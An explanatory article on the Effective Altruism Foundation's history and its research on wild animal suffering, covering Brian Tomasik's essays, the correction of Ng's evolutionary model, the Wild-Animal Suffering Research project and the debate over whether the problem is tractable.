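# Wild Animal Suffering in the Work of the Effective Altruism Foundation

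## The Foundation, its projects and the people behind them

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity that started and housed projects for reducing suffering, first from Basel and from 2016 mainly from Berlin. One project dealt with wild animal suffering, which is the suffering of animals in nature from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators, whether or not humans are involved. EAF's research institute worked increasingly on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing suffering on an enormous scale. The AI work came to take priority, although some of the same people cared about both.

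The Foundation took its name from effective altruism, which Lucius Caviola, a co-founder and former director of the Foundation, describes as a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of benefiting others. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information*, a notice for Dutch donors, states that the charity's purpose under its charter is to improve the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible". Sentient beings are those that can feel, so the charter covered animals, including wild ones. It also lists poverty, international cooperation and future technologies as fields of work, so AI fell within its scope too.

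| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2013 | Brian Tomasik and others start the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) |
| 2014 | Sentience Politics and Raising for Effective Giving begin |
| November 2015 | EAF takes over the activities of its main predecessor |
| June 2016 | FRI expands its research on wild animal suffering |
| End of 2016 | EAF's leadership changes |
| June 2017 | Sentience Politics splits; Wild-Animal Suffering Research (WASR) starts under EAF |
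| January 2019 | WASR and Utility Farm merge into Wild Animal Initiative (WAI) |
| March 2020 | FRI becomes the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) |

### Origins in Basel

EAF grew out of organised secular humanism. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German foundation, wants to establish a rational, evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions, according to its *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment*. Its Swiss chapter, GBS Switzerland, was based in Basel. The foundation and its chapter launched a joint project on effective altruism, which the foundation's *Effective Altruism* introduces with the question of how to improve as many sentient lives as possible.

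GBS Switzerland shared its projects with a second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) says this was because EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier, so it received some large early gifts and employed some of the staff. GBS Switzerland handed all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and EACH dissolved that December.

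Several EAF projects are therefore older than EAF's role in running them. When EAF writes that it founded FRI in 2013, "it" means the circle around the two associations. In 2014 GBS Switzerland still described itself as doing research "in collaboration with" FRI. Adriano Mannino, a philosopher and co-founder of EAF, was a central figure in that circle. EAF later called him "the main creative mind behind many of our activities".

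### Tomasik and the Foundational Research Institute

Brian Tomasik, an American who worked on Bing's search results as a Microsoft engineer from 2009 to 2013, writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future "from a suffering-focused perspective". Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. If a donor can either spare a patient a week of agony or give a week of delight to someone who is already content, then on these views the donor should help the patient. Many who hold them think this is true even if the delight would be as intense as the agony.

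Tomasik began putting his essays online in 2006, at first under a title about utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering. He renamed the site in 2008 because, as he recounts on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he no longer endorsed the conventional form of utilitarianism and the word put many people off. The site includes his 2009 essay on the importance of wild animal suffering. He was also active on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians that Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, counts among the four communities that converged into effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. From 2012 to 2015 he sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors.

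On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a poll on Facebook to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) dates from that month. Volunteers did all of its work in the first year, so the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* lists no expenses for 2013. Tomasik left Microsoft in October. By 2014 he was working with friends in Switzerland on how best to reduce suffering, and he thought that people with this aim should spend several years on basic questions before committing to particular campaigns.

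The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on Tomasik credits him with establishing the wild animal field, "perhaps more than any other individual", though the forum is part of the effective altruism movement, to which he belongs. Even the Foundational Research Institute's *Research Plans 2016* (2016), which calls his essay seminal, names Yew-Kwang Ng, David Pearce and Oscar Horta as writers who also helped the wild animal movement to emerge.

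FRI contributed the concept of an s-risk, or suffering risk, which is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published a paper on such risks in September 2016, and Max Daniel presented the idea at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017. For example, if humans settled other planets and stocked them with wild animals, they could reproduce the hunger and disease of nature on each one. FRI planned a survey on this possibility for 2016, to find out whether vegetarians or environmentalists were more inclined than others to favour spreading life into space. FRI's work on s-risks therefore overlapped with its work on wild animal suffering, though the two subjects later competed for its attention.

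### Sentience Politics and Raising for Effective Giving

Sentience Politics was EAF's animal advocacy project. Its slogan was "Politics for all sentient beings", and it opposed speciesism, the practice of giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. In 2016 it filed ballot initiatives for the basic rights of primates in Basel and for vegan menu options in Lucerne. It also researched which kinds of animal advocacy are most effective. EAF usually gave 2014 as the founding year, though its later list of projects gives 2013. Work seems to have begun before the formal start, since the accounts show that about a quarter of the predecessors' spending in 2013 went to a project of that name.

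Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which began in 2014, persuaded professional poker players to donate to charities that the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) considered effective. It raised more than $14 million in total, of which more than $3 million went to animal welfare. At the end of 2017, EAF called significant further growth in poker "intractable" because additional activities no longer brought in much more money. A problem is tractable to the extent that extra money or work is likely to produce progress on it. Nobody knew whether wild animal suffering was tractable in this sense, but the Wild-Animal Suffering Research team said it hoped to make progress towards an answer.

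In 2016 all three projects contributed to the work on wild animal suffering. FRI did research. Sentience Politics published articles, held talks and conferences, and tried to build an animal movement that took nature into account. REG made grants to animal organisations, many of which, according to FRI, were also raising awareness of wild animal suffering. This account comes from a document that ends with an appeal for donations, so it may present the division of labour somewhat too favourably. According to the appeal, donors to FRI paid into EAF's bank account and wrote "FRI" on the transfer, which earmarked the donation for that project alone.

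### The change of leadership and the split of June 2017

Sentience Politics grew fast in 2016 and began to expand internationally in the second half of the year. The Effective Altruism Foundation admitted in *Our plans for 2017* that it had not always explained this expansion adequately, and announced a review of the project's direction "in the wake of our recent leadership change".

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* dates that change in executive management to the end of 2016. Around the same time, Mannino resigned as president and board member. EAF cited strategic differences between him and the management, his wish to focus on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with new projects he planned to co-found. It did not say what the strategic differences were, so connecting his departure with the ranking of animals against AI would be a guess.

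The review that followed concluded that EAF had grown too quickly in some areas without enough long-term planning. Early in 2017, EAF gave up the international expansion of Sentience Politics and narrowed the project to political campaigns in Switzerland and research for animal advocates. Sentience Politics then launched a national ballot initiative to abolish factory farming, a goal since its founding. EAF now judged that the political work would have a better chance if it were separate from the research division.

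In June 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF) *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* announced the separation. Sentience Politics became independent, kept the Swiss political campaigns and made the factory farming initiative its priority. Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass took over as co-directors. Jonas Vollmer and Tobias Pulver stayed on the Sentience Politics board, and EAF continued to help with administration, fundraising and legal matters.

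The advocacy research went to a new organisation, the Sentience Institute, under Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis), who had both worked for Sentience Politics. EAF gave it a $60,000 grant, which the Sentience Institute wrote at its launch was enough for its initial costs and all expenses through December. The institute's mission was to expand humanity's moral circle, the range of beings whose interests people take into account, and it started with farmed animals. Its launch plans included research on wild animals only as something a donor could fund with a restricted gift.

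EAF kept the wild animal project, with Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander as its researchers, because it considered this "one of EAF's strongest research niches", it said. Yet it continued the work as a side project under a separate name, Wild-Animal Suffering Research (WASR), with far more independence in planning and financing than its other projects had. EAF handled the accounts, but WASR received only donations earmarked for it, not money from EAF's general funds.

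EAF was pleased with the outcome of the split but listed the process among its mistakes of the year. For long periods, neither EAF nor the Sentience Politics staff knew what the outcome would be, and EAF called the talks "unnecessarily time-consuming and strenuous". It promised to define responsibilities and objectives well in advance in future. This account comes from EAF's management; Witwicki and Reese mentioned no difficulties when they introduced the Sentience Institute.

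### When the wild animal project began

According to the EA Forum, WASR began in 2016 as an EAF project and was part of Sentience Politics for about a year. EAF and the WASR team, however, both say it began in June 2017.

The expanded research programme began in 2016, before WASR became a project in June 2017. In June 2016 FRI announced that it was greatly increasing its work on wild animal suffering. Tomasik was to lead the team and do his own research. The team would have up to three full-time researchers under him if funding allowed, and the first candidates had already started their trial periods. At some point in the following year the work moved to Sentience Politics. The exact date is hard to establish because EAF's plans for 2017 don't mention wild animals under either project. With the split, the research got its own name and, that summer, its own website. By then Tomasik was no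 longer the announced leader, and EAF named only Brennan and Eskander.

### After the split

WASR stayed with EAF for about a year and a half. On 21 January 2019, Wild Animal Initiative (2019) announced its formation through the merger of WASR and Utility Farm, two groups whose work overlapped.

EAF handed off its community building in the German-speaking countries in 2018 and later moved to London. On 6 March 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced that this would be FRI's new name and that the EAF brand would remain only in the names of legal entities. The staff and some outsiders had found the old name confusing and grandiose for such a small research group. The staff also left the word "suffering" out of the new name and put it in the tagline, because in their experience academics associated it with direct charity or with activism on near-term causes.

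CLR moved into an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Effective Altruism Foundation entered liquidation on 16 December 2024 and ceased operations in 2025.

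## The case for wild animals: Tomasik's essays and the advocacy built on them

Tomasik first published *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* on his website in July 2009, under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. He then reworked it for the academic journal *Relations* (Tomasik 2015), which listed him as a research consultant at FRI. He kept editing the online version, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, until May 2020.

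Much of the case was older than the essay. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed welfare biology, a science that would study which animals are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how people could increase it. He already argued that most wild animals probably fare badly, because most species have far more young than survive to mate. The philosopher Oscar Horta made a similar case from population dynamics in 2010, and David Pearce wrote in 2012 about a possible welfare state for elephants. FRI named these three writers alongside Tomasik, who gathered the arguments in one place and turned them into advice for animal activists.

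### The argument

Tomasik begins by citing an estimate of 10¹⁸ insects, more than a hundred million for every human. He puts the number of copepods, tiny ocean crustaceans, at a similar magnitude. Scientists disagree about whether insects can suffer, so he multiplies the number of animals by the probability that they are sentient. Even if that probability were only 1%, the expected number of sentient insects would be 10¹⁶, or more than a million per person. He concedes that the argument is weaker if the intensity of an animal's feelings depends on the size of its brain.

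Most of these animals die young. Tomasik quotes figures from the writer Fred Hapgood: a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more. If the population stays roughly the same size, on average only two of each pair's young survive to replace their parents. If a pair has 1,000 young, the other 998 die first.

Many of the deaths are painful. A zebra takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws, birds with salmonellosis shiver and convulse, and in ice storms some birds freeze to their perches. Tomasik argues that natural selection does not favor bearable deaths, since an animal's feelings no longer affect its reproduction once death is inevitable. He thinks an animal that lives for a few days or weeks can hardly enjoy enough to outweigh such a death. Most animals in nature are small and short-lived, so he concludes that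 suffering there plausibly exceeds happiness.

Tomasik then answers the objection that intervening would only make things worse. The philosopher Peter Singer took this view in 1973, when a reader asked him whether we should stop lions from eating gazelles. Tomasik agrees that quick fixes are dangerous, but argues that people already alter ecosystems through farming, cities, pesticides and climate change, so they are choosing between kinds of interference. They could at least estimate the effects on animals. Matthew Clarke and Ng did this in 2006 for a cull of starving kangaroos at an Australian army base, by combining population ecology with welfare economics. Tomasik calls their analysis crude but thinks it shows that such estimates are possible.

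If most wild lives are bad, then building a car park over a meadow prevents suffering, because it prevents animals from existing. In *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2016) criticised Ng for recommending environmental preservation as a way to help animals. Two of the people whom FRI credited with the movement therefore disagreed about whether to preserve wild habitat.

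Tomasik recommended that activists focus on research and outreach, starting with philosophers, animal activists, transhumanists and scientists, rather than start clearing forests. He warned them against making enemies of the many people who value wilderness. He wanted concern for wild animals to spread partly because of what future humans might do with ecosystems beyond Earth.

### What the number of deaths leaves open

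How much suffering the 998 deaths involve depends on how many of the young can feel anything and how bad their short lives are. Suppose each short life has a value of −1, counting happiness minus suffering. The two survivors would then each need a life worth +499 to balance the total. If their lives are worth only +100 each, the total is 200 minus 998, or −798. But the total is about +100 if only one in ten of the young can feel anything before it dies, or if all of them are sentient but their short lives are only a tenth as bad. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

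Tomasik's evidence that the young are sentient comes largely from a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, which recommends protecting fish and amphibians once they can feed independently. Striped bass reach that point quickly. They start to hunt small crustaceans a few days after hatching, and a female produces nearly half a million eggs. Tomasik concludes that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young may well be conscious when they die, and that his conclusion about suffering therefore stands. This does not follow, because one in ten is a nontrivial fraction and yet makes the total positive in the example above.

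The evidence on sentience has grown since then. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale*, a post on the EA Forum, cites reviews from 2019 to 2022 which found that many small animals are more likely to be sentient than people commonly believe. This strengthens the case for giving these animals moral weight, but it does not show how good or bad their lives are.

Tomasik relies on his own judgement about how bad the deaths are, and he is more open about this in the version hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk than in the journal article. In the hosted version, he writes that he would give up several years of life to avoid the average death in the wild, and he calls his belief that most animals suffer more than they enjoy "somewhat controversial". He also writes that he "personally would prefer not to exist" rather than be born an insect. In the journal article, this became "there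 are reasons to think" that not existing would be better. The journal wording sounds more objective, but he gives no further evidence for the claim.

The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit disagree with Tomasik about death, daily life and reproduction. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* they argue that most animals may have lives worth living. *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, Faunalytics' summary of their case, says that many predators kill fairly quickly and that an injured animal may go into shock, which numbs the pain. Tomasik had already accepted that the body's own painkillers may help some prey, but he pointed out that many go on struggling violently and that the same reasoning would excuse brutal slaughter on farms. His argument shows that some deaths are terrible, but we would still need to know how common they are.

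He also concedes that fur protects animals from cold that would torment a human, and that evolution is unlikely to favour constant stress, which would waste energy. Short-lived animals might also suffer less from a given injury, because they have less to lose by taking risks. He is more confident in answering those who ask why wild animals don't kill themselves if their lives are so bad. He replies that most animals probably don't understand death and that evolution would favour a will to live even in miserable animals.

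Tomasik calls species with many short-lived offspring "r-selected". Ecologists largely gave up the theory behind this term in the 1990s because many species don't fit it. Marine turtles, for example, have many young but also live long. Even without the theory, most offspring of species that have many young must die before reproducing if the population is stable. But they don't necessarily die in their first days, and an animal that lives for months has more time to enjoy itself. Ozy Brennan discussed whether early deaths imply bad lives in a 2017 article for WASR, *Infant Mortality and the Argument from Life History*.

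### The error in Ng's model

Tomasik also cited a 1995 paper in which Ng tried to prove mathematically, under assumptions that seemed reasonable, that evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment. Zach Groff, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, noticed an error in the proof, and he and Ng corrected it in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019).

In the model, animals that reproduce feel enjoyment and animals that fail to reproduce suffer. Both feelings use the body's resources, and evolution keeps the total used as low as it can. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail for each one that succeeds. More intense suffering uses extra resources in *n* animals for each one that would use them for more intense enjoyment. Evolution therefore limits suffering to the point where *n* × *E*′ = *S*′, where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and extra suffering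 that one animal would get from using one more unit of resources. So as failures become more common, more animals suffer, but each of them suffers less.

Ng had assumed that the growing number of sufferers would always outweigh the milder suffering. He required only diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of cost adds less feeling than the one before. To see why this is not enough, suppose that the strength of a feeling equals its cost raised to some power below 1. All such powers give diminishing returns. In the family with 998 early deaths and two survivors, *n* is 499, and the equation gives these results:

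| Power | Enjoyment of one survivor compared with suffering of one failure | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | about 8 times as great | Suffering is about 63 times enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 499 times as great | Suffering and enjoyment are equal |
| 3/4 | about 124 million times as great | Enjoyment is about 249,000 times suffering |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. Groff and Ng show that suffering must exceed enjoyment if even the square of the function has diminishing returns, which in this example means a power below 1/2. They know of no biological evidence on whether this condition holds, and conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to be greater. They also tried a logarithmic function, which research on perception makes plausible, and again either could be greater. With that function, the balance may shift further towards suffering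 for animals with more intense experiences. Tomasik had guessed that large, long-lived animals probably have better lives.

Tomasik added a note about the error to his online essay and said that he had not looked into it in depth. *Most Animals Have Bad Lives*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, offers a different defence, arguing that models so simple and so dependent on their assumptions reveal little about real animals. That is fair, but it counts equally against using Ng's original proof as support. Without the proof, the pessimistic case depends on judgements about how bad short lives and early deaths are.

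The correction changes less than it seems to for people with suffering-focused ethics, because they don't need to show that wild animals' suffering outweighs their happiness. Tomasik wrote that many wild animals undeniably have dreadful experiences, whatever the balance. The correction matters most for judging habitat destruction, which someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight now has much less reason to welcome.

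### What Sentience Politics told the public

Sentience Politics made a simpler case on its website, in a collection of articles that EAF later republished. EAF's *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering* starts from the golden rule: we would want help if we were starving or being eaten alive, so we should try to help wild animals. It argues that pain is equally bad on a factory farm and in a forest, and that the victim doesn't care whether a human caused it.

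Sentience Politics then assessed the problem by scale, neglect and tractability, three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes. It estimated that there are thousands or perhaps millions of wild animals for every human, and it called the number of people working on the problem negligible. It admitted that tractability was unknown and looked low at first glance, yet concluded that wild animal suffering should be a top priority for effective altruists. It wanted research in welfare biology, followed by a long phase of small trials and perhaps, eventually, a large intervention.

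One of the article's arguments is weak. To critics who pointed to humanity's poor record of meddling with nature, Sentience Politics replied that this record came from selfish interventions and that altruistic ones had no bad record. But it had just said that nobody had seriously tried to reduce wild animal suffering, so altruistic interventions had no good record either. The article also gave no hint of Tomasik's most controversial conclusion, that preventing wild animals from existing might be the kindest option.

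The article included a talk by Adriano Mannino and Ruairí Donnelly on strategies for helping wild animals and on possible objections. Sentience Politics also held conferences, and one on wild animals was due in 2017, but it is unclear whether it took place.

In May 2016 Sentience Politics published *Reducing suffering among invertebrates such as insects*, a policy paper by Simon Knutsson, a researcher at FRI. Knutsson reviewed the evidence on whether invertebrates feel pain. Cockroaches on morphine put up with heat for longer, for instance, and fruit flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. But some insects keep walking on an injured limb, or keep eating while another animal eats them. He concluded that the evidence was uncertain, but that even a small chance of suffering was important because there are so many invertebrates.

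His demands mostly concerned animals that people use or kill:

- Scientists and teachers should avoid using invertebrates where possible.
- Nobody should use them for food, animal feed, silk or shellac.
- Farmers should choose the least painful ways of protecting crops, and researchers should look for better ones.
- Where these uses continue, rules should at least reduce the suffering.

For wild invertebrates, Knutsson asked only that policy analyses consider how much suffering a policy causes or prevents. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that future wild invertebrates would benefit from coming into existence, but he did not call for fewer of them. The paper deliberately kept to what he called the more mainstream actions. He mentioned Tomasik's proposal to replace grass lawns with artificial materials to reduce insect suffering, but did not adopt it.

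### Tomasik's worry about vegan advocacy

EAF promoted both vegan food and concern for wild animals, but Tomasik feared that the first could undermine the second. In *Does the Animal-Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation?*, first published in 2013, he observed that many animal advocates also defend wilderness. Some believe that animals are happy there. Others value nature for its own sake, or hold that animals have a right to be left alone. The philosopher Tom Regan, for example, thought that wildlife managers should be mainly concerned with "letting animals be". If a vegan campaign also wins people over to such views, and they then protect habitats full of suffering animals, the campaign could cause more suffering than it prevents. Tomasik found this possibility serious enough to question whether most animal charities did more good than harm.

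His evidence is a long collection of quotations, many of them from vegan internet forums. They show that the attitude exists, but he selected them, and he acknowledged that correlation is not causation. Veganism and environmentalism may appeal to the same sort of people. Some friends of his began a survey in 2013 but did not publish it because its method had problems. Animal Charity Evaluators later ran two experiments in which people read a message and then answered questions about wild animals. Tomasik thought these useful but wanted to know what vegans come to believe over many years, which experiments based on reading a few paragraphs cannot measure.

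His remedy was to talk about wild animals directly, and he addressed vegans in *Why Vegans Should Care about Suffering in Nature* (2015). By November 2017 he doubted this approach too. He wrote that a larger movement for wild animals might attract people who care about the animals' happiness and freedom as well as their suffering, and who would therefore want to preserve habitats. He now saw more value in promoting suffering-focused ethics in general.

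### How much influence the essays had

FRI's praise of Tomasik's essay is weak evidence that the essay was influential, because he had co-founded FRI and the praise appeared in an appeal for donations.

Knutsson's paper is better evidence of Tomasik's influence because it lists him as an adviser, cites several of his essays and states in a footnote that it draws on his work. The reading list for *The Relevance of Wild Animal Suffering* also includes his essay, along with works by Ng, Horta, Pearce and the philosopher Jeff McMahan. So Tomasik clearly shaped what Sentience Politics published, though he was not its only source.

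His critics, who had less reason to flatter him, also treated him as important. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply that rejects his argument, describes him as apparently the main current proponent of the view and credits him with developing Ng's work. This suggests that people in effective altruism who wanted to dispute the idea went to Tomasik's version of it. It doesn't show how many people changed their minds, or whether Ng's and Horta's writings would have produced a similar movement without him. Articles and talks also can't show that any wild animal suffered less.

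## The research programme and the organisation it became

### FRI's plan of June 2016

Tomasik had advised activists to do research before trying to change ecosystems, and in June 2016 the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) announced a programme for that research. It asked donors for $180,000 to run the full programme for two years, which would secure Tomasik's position and help pay for his team. It also planned to spend $140,000 with Sentience Politics on recruiting researchers, building a movement and raising awareness among people who already opposed speciesism. FRI hoped that establishing welfare biology as a field would inspire larger efforts later.

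Three of the plan's nine questions called for surveys. One was the question about spreading life into space. In another, FRI wanted to find out whether vegetarians and vegans are more willing than others to help wild animals. For the third, it planned to ask entomologists how insects typically die, what limits their numbers, and whether cropland contains more or fewer of them than other land. The entomologists' answers would have been especially useful because insects make up most of the animals in Tomasik's argument.

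Other questions required a search through existing research. FRI asked whether levels of cortisol, a hormone that many animals release under stress, could show how well wild animals live compared with domestic ones. A case study would check David Pearce's estimates of what a welfare state for elephants would cost. FRI thought a convincing proposal would have symbolic value by showing that people could help wild animals with today's technology. FRI also asked about the potential and risks of gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of edited DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a whole population.

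One philosophical question for FRI was how to handle what philosophers call a variant of the two-envelopes problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that an insect's pain matters as much as a human's and that it matters a millionth as much. If you measure in units of human pain, an insect's pain is worth about half a human's on average, so one human equals about two insects. If you measure in units of insect pain, one human equals about 500,000 insects on average. The probabilities are the same in both calculations and don't determine which unit to use.

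At the end of 2017 Wild-Animal Suffering Research, the project that continued the work, listed what it had done. Only some of it matches FRI's questions:

| FRI's question | Planned method | Related work in WASR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarians' attitudes to wild animals | Survey | None |
| Attitudes to spreading life into space | Survey | None |
| How insects live and die | Survey of entomologists | None |
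| Cortisol and other signs of welfare | Research | A review of welfare measures |
| A welfare state for elephants | Case study | A paper on euthanising elderly elephants |
| Effects of farming on wild animals | Research | A grant to study crop growing in the US |
| Effects of climate change | Research | None |
| Moral weight of small minds | Philosophy | None |
| Gene drives | Research | No separate paper |

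FRI appears not to have published the two attitude surveys. Animal Charity Evaluators ran a similar study in 2016, *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?*, in which it showed 612 people one of three leaflets at random. Two leaflets argued for a change of diet, one because of cruelty to farmed animals and the other because of damage to the environment. The third asked people to help homeless shelters. Animal Charity Evaluators found some evidence that the environmental leaflet made people less willing to intervene in nature. Both leaflets about diet made people more opposed to creating new habitats on other planets or in computers. The experiment didn't test what vegetarians themselves believe, which is what FRI had asked.

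### Three part-time researchers

WASR was much smaller than the team FRI had wanted. Its staff were Persis Eskander, Ozy Brennan and Georgia Ray, who had a background in microbiology. Together they worked 45 hours a week, or 1.125 full-time posts by Eskander's count. The project ran on a $30,000 grant from the animal welfare fund of Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and has specialists choose the recipients. Eskander also won $6,400 from the Animal Advocacy Research Fund to study how growing crops harms wild vertebrates in the United States. Both grants came from outside EAF.

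Two of WASR's first papers were about how people kill wild animals to control their numbers. According to Faunalytics' *An Analysis of Lethal Methods of Wildlife Population Control*, the paper on vertebrates estimated that people kill at least 25 million vertebrates a year for this purpose. It compared hunting, chemicals and the release of diseases that affect a single species. These methods may cause more suffering than natural deaths do, but nobody had done the detailed research needed to check. Contraceptive vaccines and genetic modification looked more humane, but neither had been tested on a large scale. If fewer animals are born, the population can stay below the number that the habitat can feed, and fewer starve.

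The paper on invertebrates started from the view that insects, if they can suffer, probably have bad lives, so killing them painlessly or preventing them from reproducing could be good. Until more research was available, it favoured fast-acting insecticides that kill many kinds of insect, combined with ways of changing insects' behaviour. This recommendation was bold given how little evidence supported it. Such insecticides also kill insects that do the crop no harm, which is hard to defend if their lives are worth living. Faunalytics also pointed out that neither paper had data on what the interventions cost.

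Wild Animal Initiative, the successor organisation, was more careful. Howe (2019), in *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare*, estimated that insecticides kill or harm 3.5 quadrillion insects a year on about 100 million acres of American farmland. But the organisation now found it difficult to recommend any insecticide as more humane, because too much was unknown. It could say only that insecticides that act on nerves and muscles work faster than others.

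WASR also reviewed ways of measuring suffering in *"Fit and Happy": How Do We Measure Wild-Animal Suffering?* This is apparently the paper behind Faunalytics' *Measuring Wild Animal Suffering*, which describes a survey of research on domestic and captive animals. Scientists often let an animal choose between two conditions, or test how hard it will work for a reward. The review found 13 limitations in this type of research. For example, animals may prefer a worse place because they know it. The review also found that cortisol alone is a poor measure of suffering, because an animal may also release it when preparing for something good. Chronic stress is more informative about an animal's life but is difficult to measure. The author suggested studying a few species closely and generalising from them.

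Another review, *Parasite Load and Disease in Wild Animals*, covered how common disease and parasites are in nature. Prevalence figures are a necessary start, but they don't show how much each infection hurts.

Eskander took a different approach in a paper on "human appropriation of net primary productivity", which she presented at a London conference in 2017. Net primary productivity is the solar energy that plants turn into organic matter, and Scientific American's *The Lion's Share* describes it as the chief source of food. Human appropriation is the share of potential plant growth that people take for food, animal feed, fuel and fibre. If land could produce ten tonnes of plant matter a year and people take four, they appropriate 40% and leave six tonnes for wild animals and other organisms.

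Tomasik explained on the website Reducing Suffering that, under certain assumptions, plant growth gives a rough idea of how much morally relevant brain activity an ecosystem can support. Researchers concerned about wild animals can therefore estimate how farming affects them without counting them. But one tonne of leaves may feed a few deer or a huge number of caterpillars, and a measure of plant growth doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether the animals' lives are good or bad, so it can't settle whether it is good for humans to appropriate a large share of plant growth.

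Most of WASR's early work reviewed other people's research. A good review can bring scattered findings together, compare methods and identify gaps, but it can't supply missing measurements. The reviewers often had to guess whether results from captive and farmed animals also applied to wild ones. The team was open about these limits and titled one blog post *We Have No Idea If There Are Cost-Effective Interventions Into Wild-Animal Suffering*.

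### The dispute over tractability

WASR made tractability its central question for 2018. In a guest post on the subject for Animal Charity Evaluators, Eskander estimated that at most 15 people worked on the problem, with less than $250,000 a year. She wanted to know three things:

- Are there large-scale interventions that do more good than harm?
- How much do they cost for the suffering they prevent?
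- Would people accept them?

If vets treated sick animals on a large scale, more would survive, and the larger population might run short of food. Eskander therefore wanted basic research before anyone promoted particular measures. She gave an example from farming, where animals are much easier to observe. Campaigners had persuaded many companies to stop using battery cages, but an investigation later found that the evidence that this helped the hens was weaker than people had believed.

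In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, the philosophers Delon and Purves (2018) accept that suffering gives us a reason to prevent it. But they argue that we have no reason to expect a large intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it, because ecosystems are so hard to predict. They apply this argument to two proposals that rely on gene editing, and also discuss the moral downsides such interventions might have.

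Eskander linked to Delon and Purves's paper in her post. She replied to this kind of objection that our ignorance is a reason not to intervene yet, and that research could reduce it. Delon and Purves are closer to this position than their title suggests. They conclude that justifying an intervention requires models that predict its effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and animals' well-being, a requirement WASR could have included in its own research plan.

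The remaining disagreement is about how much research can achieve. If biologists give deer in a forest a contraceptive, they can check whether fewer deer starve by counting them. It is much harder to measure the effect on insects that eat the plants the deer would have eaten, and there are far more insects than deer. If side effects like this are usually larger than the intended benefit and impossible to measure, more research will mainly confirm the pessimists' view. If researchers can measure them, or show that they are small, some interventions may be worth trying. The answer may also differ between interventions, so it is risky to call the whole field intractable.

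Eskander (2018), in *Crucial Considerations in Wild Animal Suffering*, gave a further reason to do research first. New information is especially valuable when we have little evidence for a belief, as long as the information is cheap to obtain. This is a good argument for research by a team of three part-timers, but a less convincing one for research with a budget of millions. It fails if no result would change what anyone does.

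She also tried to score the cause for people who give great weight to the far future, on a scale where a two-point difference means a factor of ten. Farm animal welfare got 13 points and wild animal welfare 12, because she thought farm animal welfare was much more tractable. Her reference point, work to make AI beneficial, got 15, or about 30 times the importance of wild animal welfare. She warned her audience not to take the scores at face value.

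She thought people could do a few things immediately. In 80,000 Hours' *Animals in the wild often suffer a great deal*, an interview on a careers podcast, she suggested killing wild-caught fish more humanely instead of letting them suffocate for hours. This avoids most of Delon and Purves's objection, since people catch the fish anyway, but it does nothing about hunger, disease or predators.

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen later went further than Eskander, arguing in *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics* (2022) that humans have a collective duty to research and provide large-scale help for wild animals. But he bases this partly on the still disputed claim that most wild lives are terrible because most young die in infancy.

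WASR planned a two-year strategy to determine whether wild animal suffering was tractable, and Eskander accepted that it might not be. Brennan was to review contraception, disease control, extra feeding and predator control, while Ray studied what wild animals experience. Eskander sought between $100,173 and $161,205 for the next 18 months, depending on whether WASR could hire another full-time researcher. A year later, WASR still had no solutions to offer and was about to become part of another organisation.

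### The merger and the turn to universities

Utility Farm, a small group that Abraham Rowe had helped to found, worked on many of the same problems. In 2018 Eskander hosted a panel, *Building Support for Wild Animal Suffering*, where Rowe and Brennan discussed how to make the case honestly without resorting to radical or speculative proposals. Both groups also spent much of that year trying to interest academics in welfare biology.

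They merged in January 2019, with the support of both boards. At first, Wild Animal Initiative wanted to study wild animals' lives, develop near-term measures such as more humane insecticides, and pay young academics to promote the subject among their colleagues. Rowe became its executive director but resigned that April. In *Wild Animal Initiative is hiring an Executive Director*, Rowe (2019) explained that academic communities had turned out to be critical to long-term success and that the organisation needed someone better suited to building them. He thought the organisation might have held itself back by not starting the search sooner.

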